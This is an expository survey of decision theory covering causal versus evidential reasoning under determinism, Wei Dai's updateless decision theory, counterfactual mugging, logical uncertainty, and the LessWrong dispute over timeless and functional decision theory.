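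If an agent is confident but not certain that determinism is true, Joyce would have her evaluate her options as if it were false. Kment objects that this could lead her to bet against determinism, where she would gain $1 if it is false and lose $1,000,000 if, as she thinks far more likely, it is true.

### Making the verdict depend on determinism

Kment's own theory keeps fixed everything that the agent's decision does not causally affect, which includes the laws as well as the past. Since those facts may rule out an act, she evaluates each act on the assumption that they leave it possible. For Bet 1, that means assuming that P is false. The value of an act A comes out as

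d · (EDT's value for A if her act is predetermined) + (1 − d) · (CDT's value for A if it is not)

where d is her probability that the unaffected facts settle whether she does A, given that they leave A possible. Alice is certain of determinism, so d is 1 and she follows EDT.

In Newcomb's problem, the advice now depends on the agent's view of determinism. Suppose again that the predictor is 99% reliable, and that the agent thinks the opaque box is as likely to be full as empty. If she is sure that her act is predetermined, she uses EDT's expected payoffs of $990,000 for one box and $11,000 for both. If she is sure that it isn't, she uses CDT's expected payoffs of $500,000 for one box and $501,000 for both.

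This produces an odd jump. Suppose she is sure that the past makes one of her acts 99% likely without settling it, and that this figure then rises to 99.9%, 99.99% and so on. The values of one-boxing and two-boxing stay at $500,000 and $501,000 until she becomes sure that the past does settle her act, and then they change suddenly. Kment replies that her relevant probabilities jump too. Once she is sure that her act is predetermined, assuming that one-boxing is possible means assuming that she will one-box, which raises her probability of a full box from 0.5 to 0.99. This explains the jump, but anyone who finds the jump implausible can still count it against the rule that produces it.

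The theory also supports causal theorists less than it seems to. On these figures, two-boxing is right only for people who are almost certain that their acts are not predetermined. Taking one box is better once d exceeds about 0.001, and an agent who thinks she is equally likely to choose either option reaches that point if she gives predetermination a probability of about 0.2%.

Ahmed has a version of the bet without determinism. Given the laws, a proposition Q about the past is 80% likely to be false if the agent takes the first bet and 80% likely to be true if she takes the second. The first bet wins $3 if Q is true and loses $1 if it is false, while the second wins $1 or loses $3. The first is better by $2 whether Q is true or false, but its expected value is 0.2 × $3 − 0.8 × $1 = −$0.20, and the second's is $0.20. Ahmed would take the second. On Kment's theory, an agent who is sure that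 nothing settles her act in advance should take the first. Neither bet guarantees a loss, so the case is much closer to an ordinary Newcomb problem, and a causal theorist can treat it as one.

### Changing the counterfactuals

Perhaps the fault lies in Lewis's account of counterfactuals. According to McNamara's *Causal Decision Theory, Context, and Determinism*, the standard theory implies that, under deterministic laws, if anything in the present were different, either the laws would be violated or the distant past would be different. Williamson and Sandgren (2021), in *Law-Abiding Causal Decision Theory*, also blame the standard semantics. With that semantics, CDT recommends denying Newtonian physics, however confident one is of its truth.

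If instead the laws stay fixed and the past varies, CDT recommends Bet 2, because P would have been false if Alice had taken Bet 1. But Kment constructs a mirror image of the bet by replacing P with the proposition that the laws, whatever they may be, combine with yesterday's actual state of the world to determine that she takes Bet 2. If the laws stay fixed, so does the truth value of this proposition, and CDT again favours the bet that is certain to lose.

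In *Causal Counterfactuals without Miracles or Backtracking*, Gallow tries to keep both the laws and the initial conditions fixed. He accepts that if you had chosen differently, no law would have been broken. He also accepts that if you had chosen differently, the universe would have had the same initial conditions. He does not accept that both would have been true together, since that is impossible. He evaluates each claim in a separate causal model, one with the choice and the laws, the other with the choice and the initial conditions. No correct model includes all three, because the choice cannot vary while the laws and the initial conditions are both fixed.

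Gallow applies this to a different bet on the past, in which the bettor is certain that the universe began in a particular state c. One option pays $10 if it did and nothing otherwise, while the other pays $1 if it did and $11 otherwise. His account allows CDT to recommend the first, as it should. But Alice does not know whether P is true. If the past would have been the same whichever bet she took, P would have had the same truth value, and Bet 1 is still better by $9. So Gallow's counterfactuals do not seem to answer Ahmed's original argument. When a bet concerns the laws and the initial conditions together, Gallow thinks it is unclear what one should do.

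Schwarz raises eleven objections in *Gallow on causal counterfactuals without miracles and backtracking*. He asks why two correct models of the world's causal structure could not be combined into a larger one. He also imagines an agent who should accept a bet that no law is broken and another that the initial conditions are c. It would be strange if she had no reason to accept a single deal equivalent to both bets, but Gallow's account gives no verdict on that deal. Gallow replied in the comments that if taking a bet means flipping a coin, one might reasonably bet that it won't land heads, or that it won't land tails, but not that it will do neither. But this last bet is on a conjunction, while Schwarz's deal is meant to add up two separate payoffs.

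### Time without a fixed past

A rule that an agent must always hold the past fixed when comparing her options uses a temporal primitive, and Alice's case is a strong argument against it. Ramsey's view that a present choice is irrelevant, for the agent, to any past event also fails in her case, since she is certain that P is true if and only if she takes Bet 2. But Kment's mirror-image bet raises a problem for holding the laws fixed too. The problem arises whenever an agent holds fixed a proposition that settles her choice, whether or not it concerns the past.

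One can accept this and still use causation in a decision theory. Kment recommends Bet 2, and his theory still has to distinguish what a decision causally affects from what it doesn't. One can also keep the idea of a "now". Alice chooses before she learns whether P is true, so her case does not bear on whether agents should update on what they observe. An evidentialist can treat her options as complete histories and still discard the ones her observations rule out, as she does when she sees the million in a transparent box. Ahmed devotes separate puzzles to the order of an agent's own choices.

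## Dai's 2009 algorithm: consequences computed from programs

Dai (2009), in *Towards a New Decision Theory*, proposed a rule that compares complete histories of the world, as an evidentialist does in Ahmed's bet, but never discards any because of what the agent has observed. The histories are runs of computer programs. This version of Updateless Decision Theory is now called UDT1, to distinguish it from UDT1.1, a 2010 revision that picks a whole policy.

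Dai asks readers to imagine being an AI's decision algorithm. The algorithm has access to its own source code, S. It receives an input X, a string of bits containing all its memories and sensory data, and must return an output string Y. It can't choose Y by simply running S, because it is deciding what S should be. So Dai asks what follows if S returns Y on input X rather than some other string Z.

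### From an output to its consequences

Suppose a program P runs S on input X and then uses the result. The rest of P's run may differ depending on whether S returns Y or Z. Dai calls these differences the computational consequences of the output.

A program can also depend on S without running it. It might contain a different piece of code, S′, that always gives the same output as S. Since S′ must return Y if S does, S's output also affects this program. Dai calls this wider class of effects logical consequences. S′ doesn't have to be fully equivalent to S. It might return only the first bit of S's output, or agree with S on only some inputs.

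The physical world enters as one more program, or more generally as a mathematical object in which S is embedded. The agent may not know which program describes its world, so S contains a list of programs P1, P2 and so on. An execution history is a complete record of what a program does when it runs. The agent's preferences take the form of a utility function U, which assigns a number to each combination E = ⟨E1, E2, …⟩ of one history per program. If what the agent wants from each program is independent of what happens in the others, U splits into separate utilities with fixed weights:

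U(E) = w1 · u1(E1) + w2 · u2(E2) + …

The weights do the work of prior probabilities for the programs.

S also needs some way to tell what its output would lead to. Dai assumes a subroutine, the "mathematical intuition", which takes each possible output Y and gives a probability for every combination of histories on the supposition that S returns Y. In the notation of McAllister (2011), in *Wei Dai's Updateless Decision Theory*, this probability is M(X, Y, E). For any given X and Y, the values of M sum to one over all the combinations E. The expected utility of Y is

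EU_X(Y) = Σ M(X, Y, E) · U(E)

and the algorithm returns the Y for which this is highest.

The formula looks much like Jeffrey's, since the probabilities vary with the option. Theorists disagree about whether this makes UDT1 a kind of EDT. The answer depends on how M computes its probabilities, which Dai left unspecified.

### Two copies in a prisoner's dilemma

In a prisoner's dilemma, two players each choose whether to cooperate or defect, without communicating. Soares and Fallenstein (2015), in *Toward Idealized Decision Theory*, use these payoffs for the player choosing the row:

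| | Other player cooperates | Other player defects |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperate | 2 | 0 |
| Defect | 3 | 1 |

In this case, both players are the same deterministic program, and each knows this. Yudkowsky and Soares describe a similar case with a psychological twin.

A CDT agent treats the other player's act as fixed. If the other player cooperates with probability p, cooperating is worth 2p and defecting is worth 3p + (1 − p) = 2p + 1. Defecting is better by 1 whatever p is, so both copies defect and get 1 each.

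For UDT1, the game is a program that runs S twice on the same input and then computes the payoffs. Both runs return the same output, so the first player gets 2 if S returns "cooperate" and 1 if it returns "defect". S therefore cooperates. The payoffs of 0 and 3 don't affect this choice, because no execution history contains two different outputs of S on the same input.

Here the link between the players is a computational consequence, because the program runs S itself both times. If someone rewrites the second player in another programming language, so that the game contains S once and an equivalent S′ once, the calculation stays the same, but the second player's move is now a logical consequence of S's output. The same reasoning applies to Newcomb's problem if the predictor simulates the agent. Dai explains that S would see that the world program runs it twice, once inside the simulator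 and once "for real", and would take one box.

This is so simple only if both runs of S receive the same input. If one input includes the words "player 1" and the other "player 2", S's outputs on them are separate mathematical facts, and M has to estimate how they are related.

The copies do not need to be perfect either. Soares and Fallenstein would cooperate with an opponent who is 90% likely to make the same move. Under their payoffs, if the moves match with probability q whichever move the agent makes, cooperating is worth 2q and defecting is worth q + 3(1 − q) = 3 − 2q. Cooperating is better when q exceeds 75%. At 90% it is worth 1.8, against 1.2 for defecting.

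Many causal theorists still think defecting is rational, because one player's move has no causal influence on the other's. Soares and Fallenstein agree that a programmer who could alter one of the copies after the copying but before the game should make that copy defect, since her change would not affect the other. But they think CDT is wrong to treat the choice of S's output the same way.

The case of identical copies is easy, but in the comments on Dai's post, he and Yudkowsky disagreed about a harder one, in which two AIs are built by different people and neither can inspect the other's code. Yudkowsky argued that everyone who works out what "the smart thing to do" is in this game is carrying out much the same computation, and that their conclusions are logically correlated. Dai doubted that the correlation was strong enough, and he worried that if nearly everyone built cooperative AIs,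 someone who built a defector would beat them all.

In *UDT shows that decision theory is more puzzling than ever*, Dai (2023) still counted this as unsolved. Suppose that nine UDT agents and one CDT agent pair up at random, and that nobody else knows which one uses CDT. Each UDT agent has an 8/9 chance of meeting another, so it can expect about 1.78 if all the UDT agents cooperate, compared with 1 if they all defect. The CDT agent always meets a cooperator and gets 3, so it does best and has no reason to adopt UDT. One commenter replied that it is always an advantage if others wrongly believe their choices are correlated with yours, just as it is to be able to cheat undetected. This explains how the CDT agent gets ahead, but doesn't give it a reason to adopt UDT.

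### Counterfactual mugging

Not updating makes no difference in the game between copies, where the agent has nothing to learn, but it does in a problem that Vladimir Nesov (2009) introduced in *Counterfactual Mugging*. Omega, the usual name on LessWrong for an honest and highly reliable predictor, tosses a fair coin. On heads, Omega asks the agent for $100. On tails, Omega gives her $10,000, but only if it predicts that she would have paid on heads. (These are the sides in Dai's code; Nesov had them reversed.) The agent first hears about the arrangement when Omega tells her that the coin has landed heads and asks for the money. She will never meet Omega again.

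Dai models this as a short program that takes the result of the toss and starts the AI with a balance of $100. On heads, the program runs S on the input "heads" and subtracts $100 if S returns "give $100". On tails, it runs a prediction routine on S and adds $10,000 if the routine predicts that S would return "give $100" on the input "heads". The two results of the toss each have a weight of 0.5. With a perfect predictor, the final balances are:

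| Output of S on "heads" | Balance after heads | Balance after tails | Weighted average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Give $100 | $0 | $10,100 | $5,050 |
| Refuse | $100 | $100 | $100 |

UDT1 pays. The $4,950 difference is Nesov's figure for the expected gain from paying, judged before the toss. An agent who updates on heads looks only at the "after heads" column and keeps her $100. EDT and CDT both recommend keeping the $100 when applied after updating on the toss, as they usually are.

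The prediction need not be anywhere near perfect. Let a be the probability that the routine predicts payment if S pays, and b the probability that it predicts payment if S refuses. Then

pay: 0.5 × 0 + 0.5 × (100 + 10,000a) = 50 + 5,000a

refuse: 0.5 × 100 + 0.5 × (100 + 10,000b) = 100 + 5,000b

Paying is better if 5,000(a − b) is more than 50, that is, if a − b is more than 0.01. So S should pay if doing so raises the chance of a favourable prediction by more than one percentage point. A predictor who is right 51% of the time about both payers and refusers is accurate enough, because a − b is then 0.51 − 0.49 = 0.02.

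The result depends on the weights. Caspian, a reader of Nesov's post, imagined a second being, No-mega, who gives $10,000 to anyone who would have refused to pay Omega. Suppose a box contains No-mega with probability p and Omega otherwise. A disposition to pay Omega is worth $4,950 × (1 − p), and a disposition to refuse is worth $10,000 × p, so paying is better only if p is below about 0.33. If p is 0.4, a UDT1 agent refuses to pay even after opening the box and finding Omega. One commenter thought it was obviously wrong to use an old prior instead of one's current beliefs. Others answered that Nesov's problem provides no reason to give No-mega much weight. That reply supports paying in the original problem but doesn't address the objection to using an old prior.

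Nesov asked whether giving up $100 for a purely "counterfactual benefit" counts as winning. An agent who has seen heads and pays is $100 poorer, and she knows she will never receive the $10,000. A common defence is that people who pay do better on average, but causal theorists can answer, as in Newcomb's problem, that a disposition worth having may still lead to an irrational act. In UDT1, the utility function already settles whether to pay, because S assigns a weight of 0.5 to what happens after tails and no input can lower that weight.

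### An urn, and updating without an updating step

Dai's second example shows how UDT1, which never updates, can get the same results as learning from observation. An urn contains five red balls and five white ones. The world program draws them one by one, and before each draw it runs S on the list of colours drawn so far. S returns a probability that the next ball will be red. It scores the base-2 logarithm of that probability if the ball is red, and the base-2 logarithm of one minus that probability if the ball is white. All 10!, or 3,628,800, orders of drawing the balls have equal weight, and S should maximise its average total score.

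Suppose the first ball is red. A Bayesian discards the orders that begin with a white ball and rescales the probabilities of the rest. Of the nine balls left, four are red, so she predicts red with probability 4/9.

UDT1 keeps every order. It considers how the average score depends on y, its output for the input "red". In half of the orders the first ball is white, so S never receives this input and y makes no difference. In the other half, the second ball is red 4/9 of the time. If y has no bearing on what S returns for other inputs, the average score is

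½ × [4/9 · log y + 5/9 · log(1 − y)] + C

where C is the part of the score that y does not affect. The expression is highest when y = 4/9, exactly the Bayesian's answer. The factor of ½ and the constant C have no influence on which y is best. In ordinary Bayesian choice, P(x) drops out of the comparison for the same reason.

In Dai's sample run, the balls came out red, red, white, white, then three reds and three whites. The predicted probabilities of red were 0.5, 0.444, 0.375, 0.429, 0.5, 0.4 and 0.25, followed by 0 for the last three balls, when no red ones remained. Someone updating after every draw would make the same predictions. The total score was −7.98. Predicting this way would earn the same total for any order, because the 252 possible sequences of five reds and five whites are equally likely and the base-2 logarithm of 1/252 is −7.98.

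The forum writer cousin_it (2010) makes the general point in *Another attempt to explain UDT* that an agent can ignore possible universes her decision cannot affect, because they "only add a constant term" to the sum she is maximising. A reader objected that a blackjack player needs to attend to the cards she holds, not to other hands she might have received. UDT1 is consistent with this, because her cards are part of the input, and her output for that input makes no difference to the deals in which she holds other cards.

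Counterfactual mugging is different because the tails run depends on what S returns for "heads". Omega never asks for money in that run, but the prediction routine's result depends on that output. Dai therefore states two conditions for ignoring a program: it never runs S on the input received, and it is logically independent of S's output for that input. UDT1 agrees with updating when both conditions hold for every program that a Bayesian would rule out, but the two can disagree when the second condition fails.

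### What takes the place of causes and times

Dai's algorithm evaluates an output by its logical consequences, whereas CDT evaluates an act by its causal effects. No physical process has to connect the output with what follows from it. In the prisoner's dilemma, the second copy's move follows from S's output even if the copies are light years apart. Ordinary causal effects still count, because the world program's later steps depend on what S returned earlier, but the rule for choosing treats them like any other logical consequence.

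The input string X takes the place of the present moment. It contains everything the agent has observed but isn't tied to a particular time. If a world program runs S on the same X today and again a century from now, S returns the same output both times, and UDT1 counts the effects of both runs. *What is Wei Dai's Updateless Decision Theory?* (AlephNeil, 2010) bases the theory partly on the view that there is no "objective present moment", but the algorithm doesn't require that view. A world program can contain clocks, and its run has earlier and later steps. S doesn't need to be given the step at which it runs, though X may include it.

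UDT1 uses a fixed weighting of programs instead of updated beliefs. Dai says that the AI keeps using its original probabilities no matter what input it sees, an idea he credits to Nesov. "Original" does not refer to the time when the AI was built, as Dai's discussion with his readers shows. He considered another algorithm, which returns whatever its creator would have put in a giant lookup table when she wrote the algorithm. Suppose that the creator follows CDT and that Omega made its prediction before she began writing. She takes the prediction as settled, so she would have the AI refuse to pay. Under UDT1, the AI pays whether the prediction came before or after its creation, provided that the prediction depends on S's output.

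Removing the present moment also limits which preferences the agent can have. UDT1's utility function U applies to complete execution histories, which do not mark any one copy as "me". In the prisoner's dilemma, both copies contain the same U, so both try to maximise the same quantity, whether that is the first player's payoff or the total. S cooperates in either case, because cooperating gives the first player 2 rather than 1, and gives a total of 4 rather than 2. But U cannot make each copy care only about itself, as Soares and Fallenstein's selfish players do. Philosophers call a preference "indexical" if it depends on who or when one is. In his 2023 post, Dai observes that UDT assumes agents have no indexical values, while humans seem to have them. This assumption also matters in counterfactual mugging. Someone who refuses to pay after seeing heads may care about how things go for her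 in the branch she is in, and UDT1 cannot represent that preference.

### Logical uncertainty

Dai named two large problems that his algorithm leaves open. One concerns the mathematical intuition, M. An agent that could work out every consequence of its output would need no probabilities in M. Real agents are uncertain about mathematics, so UDT1 needs a way to assign probabilities to the consequences they can't work out.

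Logical uncertainty is uncertainty about what follows from facts one already has. *Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) illustrates it with an observer who knows a computer's program but is unsure of its output. She might be unsure because the output depends on a coin toss she didn't see, or because the program computes whether the 87,653rd digit of π is even and she hasn't worked that out. Thinking harder can resolve only the second uncertainty. *Embedded Agency* (2019) describes an extreme case, an agent who knows exactly which mathematical description fits her universe but is still unsure of most of what that description implies.

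Standard probability theory does not allow this. If A implies B, then B must be at least as probable as A. Suppose the 87,653rd digit of π is 7. Then "1 + 1 = 2" implies that the digit is 7, in the logician's sense that A implies B unless A is true and B is false. So anyone who is certain that 1 + 1 = 2 and obeys the laws of probability must also be certain that the digit is 7.

Garrabrant and colleagues' partial solution treats the probability of a mathematical sentence as the price of a share that pays $1 if the sentence is true. Roughly, they require prices that no trader with an efficiently computable strategy and limited risk tolerance can exploit for unlimited profit. They found an algorithm that meets this condition. For example, it eventually assigns a probability of about 10% to the claim that a digit very far into π is a 7. But it uses its resources inefficiently, and its guarantees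 hold only in the long run. They call it theoretically interesting but impractical.

The output of S on X is itself a mathematical fact. S is a deterministic program, so it returns only one of the outputs it considers, but M also has to work out what would happen if S returned each of the others. Statements about what would happen in those cases are called logical counterfactuals. Soares and Fallenstein wrote in 2015 that nobody had a fully satisfactory way to formalise them, and Dai's 2023 post still lists the choice between logical counterfactuals and logical conditionals as an open problem.

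It is also unclear how much mathematics S should work out before it chooses. Suppose that S has far more computing power than the predictor in Newcomb's problem. M could simulate the predictor and learn its prediction. The content of the opaque box would then be the same under every output, so taking both boxes would be better by $1,000. But the predictor can foresee this without running S, by reasoning that such a powerful agent will simulate it and then take both boxes. It therefore leaves the opaque box empty, and S gets $1,000. UDT1 does not update on its input, but in this case M in effect updates on the result of a calculation. The obvious remedy is to be updateless about logical facts too, but Dai said in 2023 that it was unclear how to do this without creating other problems.

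Dai was not sure that an agent should maximise expected utility when its uncertainty is mathematical. He called that part of the algorithm a temporary placeholder.

### Preferences about programs

The other problem Dai named is how to translate preferences about the physical world into preferences about programs. His code for counterfactual mugging avoids this by including a variable for the AI's balance, which U can read. A program that computed a universe from its physical laws would have no such variable. Someone would have to specify which patterns in the program's run count as money, or as a person being well off, before S could compare its outputs.

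The problem is hardest in the setting that led Dai to the theory. The physicist Max Tegmark proposed that every structure that exists mathematically also exists physically. Dai reasoned that, if so, a choice can have only logical consequences. He suggested treating this as the default case, since nobody can rule it out. S would then need preferences over all mathematical structures, and its choices would matter only for structures that depend logically on its output.

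People who want to follow UDT1 themselves face a related obstacle. The algorithm has its own source code and its inputs as strings of symbols, so whether another program's output depends on the algorithm's is a well-defined mathematical question. Humans have no such description of themselves, and Dai asks how they are supposed to reason about these correlations.

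## Drescher's choice problem and the dispute over causal graphs

Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI researcher and the founder of LessWrong, summarised his timeless decision theory (TDT) in *Ingredients of Timeless Decision Theory* (2009). Trying to work out how his own theory differed, Dai commented that TDT seemed to be a "causal" theory, whereas his could be described as "evidential". To evaluate a strategy T, which maps inputs to outputs, he would take "S is logically equivalent to T" as a provisional axiom, then recompute the logical uncertainties and the expected utility. This uses no causal graph, so it needs no graph surgery. Dai thought his approach was simpler and, knowing little about Pearl's work, asked what advantage the causal one had.

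In the algorithm Dai had already posted, the agent supposes only that S returns Y on the input it has received, whereas in his comment she supposes a complete strategy, as in UDT1.1. Both versions raise the question of which of her other beliefs should change when she supposes that her algorithm gives a certain output.

### Computations as causes

A TDT agent begins with a causal graph that includes nodes for the unknown outputs of known computations. She conditions on what she knows about the initial state of her own decision computation. Then she intervenes on the node for that computation's output, and chooses the output A that maximises

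Σ P(O | do(output = A), initial state) · U(O)

where the sum runs over the outcomes O. This is CDT's formula with the output of a computation in place of a physical act. Yudkowsky, in *Timeless Decision Theory*, calls the theory "an extension of causal decision networks". He and Nate Soares later developed it into functional decision theory (FDT). According to Schwarz's *On Functional Decision Theory*, an FDT agent considers what would happen if the right choice according to FDT were A, or if it were B.

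Yudkowsky's argument for including computations in the graph uses two calculators, one on Mars and one on Venus, both set to compute 123 × 456. Suppose an engineer inspected both completely before they left Earth but never did the multiplication herself. If she learns that the one on Mars shows 56,088, she will conclude that the one on Venus does too. A graph of physical causes cannot represent this inference. Under the rules for causal graphs, two events are independent for her if neither causes the other, she knows all their common causes, and she has not observed any of their joint effects. The displays are still correlated for her, so the graph needs another node for the result of 123 × 456, with an arrow to each display.

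The same reasoning applies to Newcomb's problem. An agent who has read both her own source code and the predictor's, but has not yet decided, still finds her act correlated with the contents of the opaque box. Yudkowsky takes the unobserved common cause to be the output of her computation. Intervening on that output changes both her act and the prediction, so TDT takes one box. In *Timeless Decision Theory and Meta-Circular Decision Theory* (2009), he uses the calculators to answer the criticism that TDT simply postulates this result by altering every instance of the computation at once.

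He also thinks TDT corrects an error in CDT's predictions. A CDT agent who is about to smoke uses the base rate as her risk of cancer, even when her act is evidence that she has the gene. A TDT agent first conditions on her taste for cigarettes, as in the tickle defence, and then intervenes. One reader replied that the gene might merely strengthen a desire that everyone has. An agent who inspected her utility function would then see how much she wanted to smoke without knowing whether the gene was responsible.

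In some cases, this gives the same results as Dai's approach. If no arrows lead into a node, an intervention has nothing to delete, so conditioning on the node gives the same probabilities as intervening. The probabilities are also the same if the agent already knows the values of all the node's parents (the nodes with arrows into it). One of the replies to Dai suggested that an updateless version of TDT might therefore remove the difference between the evidential and causal approaches. The two approaches can differ only if some mathematical or physical fact upstream of the output is still uncertain.

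### Drescher's problem

The computer scientist Gary Drescher described a problem in which the upstream facts are mathematical. An agent can choose any of the actions A1 to An, and action Ai is worth i. She selects whichever action implies the facts she most prefers. She considers A7 first and correctly values it at 7. Then she considers A6. She is a utility maximiser and already knows of an action worth 7, so she reasons that she would choose A6 only if it were worth at least 7. She concludes that if she chooses A6, it is worth at least 7, although it is actually worth 6.

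In some circumstances this would be a sensible inference. Yudkowsky imagines that the agent suffers a brief bout of amnesia after choosing, and that a trustworthy source tells her she chose A6. She should conclude that she had calculated a higher expected utility for it. Suppose that, having forgotten the details, she thinks A7 was worth 7 and A6 was probably worth 6, with a 1% chance that it was worth 8. She would certainly have chosen A6 if it was worth 8, and otherwise only by a slip, which happens one time in a thousand. Her probability that it was worth 8 is now

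0.01 / (0.01 + 0.99 × 0.001) ≈ 0.91

and she should expect A6 to have been worth about 7.8. A deliberating agent who reasoned like this about each option could talk herself into the worse one.

Yudkowsky compares two ways of supposing that Lee Harvey Oswald did not shoot Kennedy. If we learned that he did not, we would conclude that someone else did. But when we ask what would have happened if he had not, we usually answer that nobody would have shot Kennedy. Yudkowsky thinks a decision requires the second kind of supposition, and that causal graphs provide exact rules for it. In TDT, the facts that make A7 the better action are logical parents of the output. Intervening on the output cuts it off from these facts, so supposing that the output is A6 gives no evidence about A6's value. Everything downstream of the output still changes, including the predictor's decision in Newcomb's problem.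 The intervention may also be needed to prevent an infinite regress, since the formula would otherwise have to model its own output to decide what to output.

Drescher's own remedy was to let the agent choose which facts to omit when she draws inferences from hypothetical actions. She would adopt whichever choice led to the best outcome, and repeat the process until her choice stopped changing. Yudkowsky objected that the result depends on the theory she starts with. An agent who started with CDT at 7 a.m. could settle permanently on using TDT wherever her source code has a physical effect after 7 a.m. and CDT for anything earlier. Her theory would then depend on the time at which she began to reflect. Drescher agreed that TDT avoids the mistake about A6. He had meant the problem only to illustrate that a theory must specify what to hold fixed.

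### Dai's two answers

Dai first answered by writing the problem as a world program that runs S on a description of the problem, then converts the action S returns into its value. To evaluate A6, S computes how the program would end if the instruction "return A6" replaced S, and gets 6. It doesn't infer that A6 must be worth more, because it is "simply not programmed to think that". Dai added that this assumes the mathematical intuition, M, works this way.

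Yudkowsky replied that an agent could do without causal graphs if she were cleanly separated from the rest of the world and knew all of it. But real agents are part of the world they model, so they have to use approximate models. Even a computer's transistors exert a slight gravitational pull on things outside it, and the computer cannot calculate all the transistors' states before it has finished calculating. He proposed dividing M into a part that invents a causal graph, which he admitted was "still magic", and a part that uses Pearl's rules to work out what follows from each output. He said a non-causal formalism for logical uncertainty that did the same job would be very interesting.

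After reading a paper by Pearl, Dai gave another answer, which accepts the inference Drescher was worried about. While S predicts the consequences of choosing A6, it should assume that A6 has higher expected utility than A7. If a very similar agent is about to make the same decision, S should predict that this agent will also choose A6. S then drops the assumption before calculating the utility of the predicted outcome, so Dai saw no point at which the assumption could cause trouble.

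Whether it can do so depends on what S may derive under the assumption. If S predicts that both agents return A6 and the program pays 6, dropping the assumption afterwards is harmless and A6 scores 6. But "S returns A6" may contradict what S can prove about itself, and anything follows from a contradiction, including that the program pays a million. S would then have predicted a payoff of a million before it dropped the assumption. The five-and-ten problem, in which an agent relies on a misleading proof about her own action, is a more developed version of this difficulty.

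Another reader suggested, much as Dai had, that an agent who simulates herself choosing A6 can let the simulated agent believe that A6 is best without believing it herself. The reply was that this requires an exact rule for which conclusions from the simulation the agent may accept outside it, whereas Pearl's rules for counterfactuals are already precise.

Yudkowsky seems right that something has to restrict what S infers from a supposed output, but that doesn't mean the restriction must come from a causal graph. Conditional probability already avoids Drescher's contradiction. If the agent is certain that A6 is worth 6, she remains certain of it after conditioning on anything with a probability above zero, including her choosing A6. If she is also certain that she will maximise utility, her probability of choosing A6 is zero, and the conditional probability is undefined. She therefore gets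 either the correct value or no value, but never 7. The contradiction can arise in deduction because she can add a false axiom and keep deriving consequences from it.

Dai's first answer also avoids the contradiction, but it is less evidential than his label suggests. Replacing S with "return A6" is very like an intervention, which replaces an act's equation with a constant. It also causes a problem when the second player in a prisoner's dilemma runs an equivalent program S′. The replacement leaves S′ unchanged, so S must work out separately what S′ will do. The provisional axiom doesn't have this problem, because anything provably equivalent to S also gives the supposed output.

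The axiom captures the links between equivalent programs but also permits Drescher's inference. Replacing it blocks that inference but loses some of the links. Yudkowsky's graph would capture the links and block the inference, provided someone had already worked out which computations depend on S's output. He acknowledged that he had no complete method for working this out, particularly for computations that reason about other computations without simulating them exactly.

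### Does a theory of choice need causes at all?

Dai and Yudkowsky returned to the subject in a LessWrong discussion in 2012. Yudkowsky now said he did not want to define anything fundamental in terms of Pearl's do-operator, because physics contains no interventions from outside. But he thought physics does contain causal relations. He regarded them as a special case of logical relations, and for the time being as primitives in his model.

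Dai asked why decision theorists should care about causality if causal relations are just a special case of logical ones and there are already theories that can handle logical relations in general. Yudkowsky answered that he was "trying to think like reality". Everything in the known universe seems to be made of causes and effects, but it might have been otherwise. For example, the universe might have contained Time-Turners, the small hourglasses in Harry Potter that send the wearer back an hour for each turn. Yudkowsky's *Causal Universes* describes them as the only part of the Harry Potter world that violates cause and effect.

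Dai didn't think this explained why causality belonged in decision theory. The universe also has three spatial dimensions, and its laws never turn two different states into the same state, but nobody builds those facts into decision theory. He saw no reason why a "causality-agnostic" theory couldn't work in universes both with and without Time-Turners. He also thought that causal reasoning might be a by-product of a more general algorithm. A sufficiently powerful AI that maximised expected utility would not need special programming to process language, and perhaps it would not need any to reason about causes either.

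Dai's point about time travel has some force against TDT as Yudkowsky formulated it. Standard causal graphs cannot contain loops, and a traveller who prevents or brings about her own journey creates one. An agent that evaluates complete histories can consider all the consistent ones, including those with loops. But a decision rule that doesn't mention causes is not thereby neutral between EDT and CDT. Nikk Effingham and Huw Price each argue that in some Newcomb problems with time travel and foreknowledge, information about the future makes it rational to choose as an evidentialist would. Bourne and Caddick Bourne find neither argument compelling. A causal theorist could likewise say that following Dai's agnostic theory leads to the wrong choices in ordinary universes.

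A commenter called Benya asked a related question about knowledge. Suppose physicists discover that the universe is a cellular automaton, a grid of cells in which each cell's next state depends on its own present state and those of its neighbours. One could describe this as a causal model. One could also assign probabilities to every possible arrangement of the cells at all times, then condition on the automaton's rule and on what one knows about the experiment. This would be extraordinarily inefficient, but Benya could not see what conclusions would be lost, and asked why we should not regard causal structure as an efficient way of compressing certain probability distributions.

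Ilya Shpitser, a researcher on causal inference, replied that causality is not about efficient encoding. If a causes b and b causes c, the graph a → b → c describes the probabilities, but the reversed graph c → b → a describes them equally well. The reason is that in either graph a and c are independent once b is known, so that

P(a, b, c) = P(a, b) · P(b, c) / P(b)

and this formula has no direction. Statisticians call such graphs observationally equivalent. The two graphs disagree about interventions, though. Suppose each variable is equally likely to be 0 or 1, and b matches each of the others 90% of the time.

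| | Probability that a = 1 | Probability that c = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Learn that b = 1 (either graph) | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Set b to 1, if a → b → c | 0.5 | 0.9 |
| Set b to 1, if c → b → a | 0.9 | 0.5 |

An agent who intervenes on b, unlike one who only conditions on it, therefore needs to know which way the arrows point, and she can't infer that from these probabilities.

Benya accepted the technical point but imagined an experiment that would settle the causal direction. If the cells of interest occupy a flat slice of a three-dimensional automaton, an apparatus can reach in from the third dimension and change b. Anyone who includes the apparatus in the model can then get the right answer by conditioning alone. In the table's example, learning that the apparatus set b to 1 leaves the probability of a at 0.5 if the true graph is a → b → c, because the apparatus, not a, accounts for b's value.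 Shpitser replied that it depends on the level of description. There are no agents, interventions or causality at the level of the automaton's rule, but talk of interventions becomes useful at the level where agents push things around, and there it is no longer true that every way of factoring the probabilities is causal.

Benya's example shows that an evidentialist can use experimental results without treating interventions as primitive, but not that she should treat her own choices as evidence about their causes. An apparatus whose movements are independent of a is a good substitute for an intervention, but a smoker's choice may depend on her genes. If b is her own act and a is a gene, conditioning on b gives the gene a probability of 0.9 whichever graph is right. Causal theorists think this is the wrong number to use, and how efficiently one compresses a probability distribution doesn't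 bear on that disagreement.

### Defining logical causation

Yudkowsky had not made clear how to find the arrows between computations. *Operationalizing FDT* (2026) proposes defining them by conditional independence, meaning by which facts stop being correlated once certain others are known. The definition is meant to capture the intuition that some mathematical facts cause others. In Newcomb's problem, the fact that the agent's algorithm takes one box seems to cause the predictor to fill the opaque box, not the reverse.

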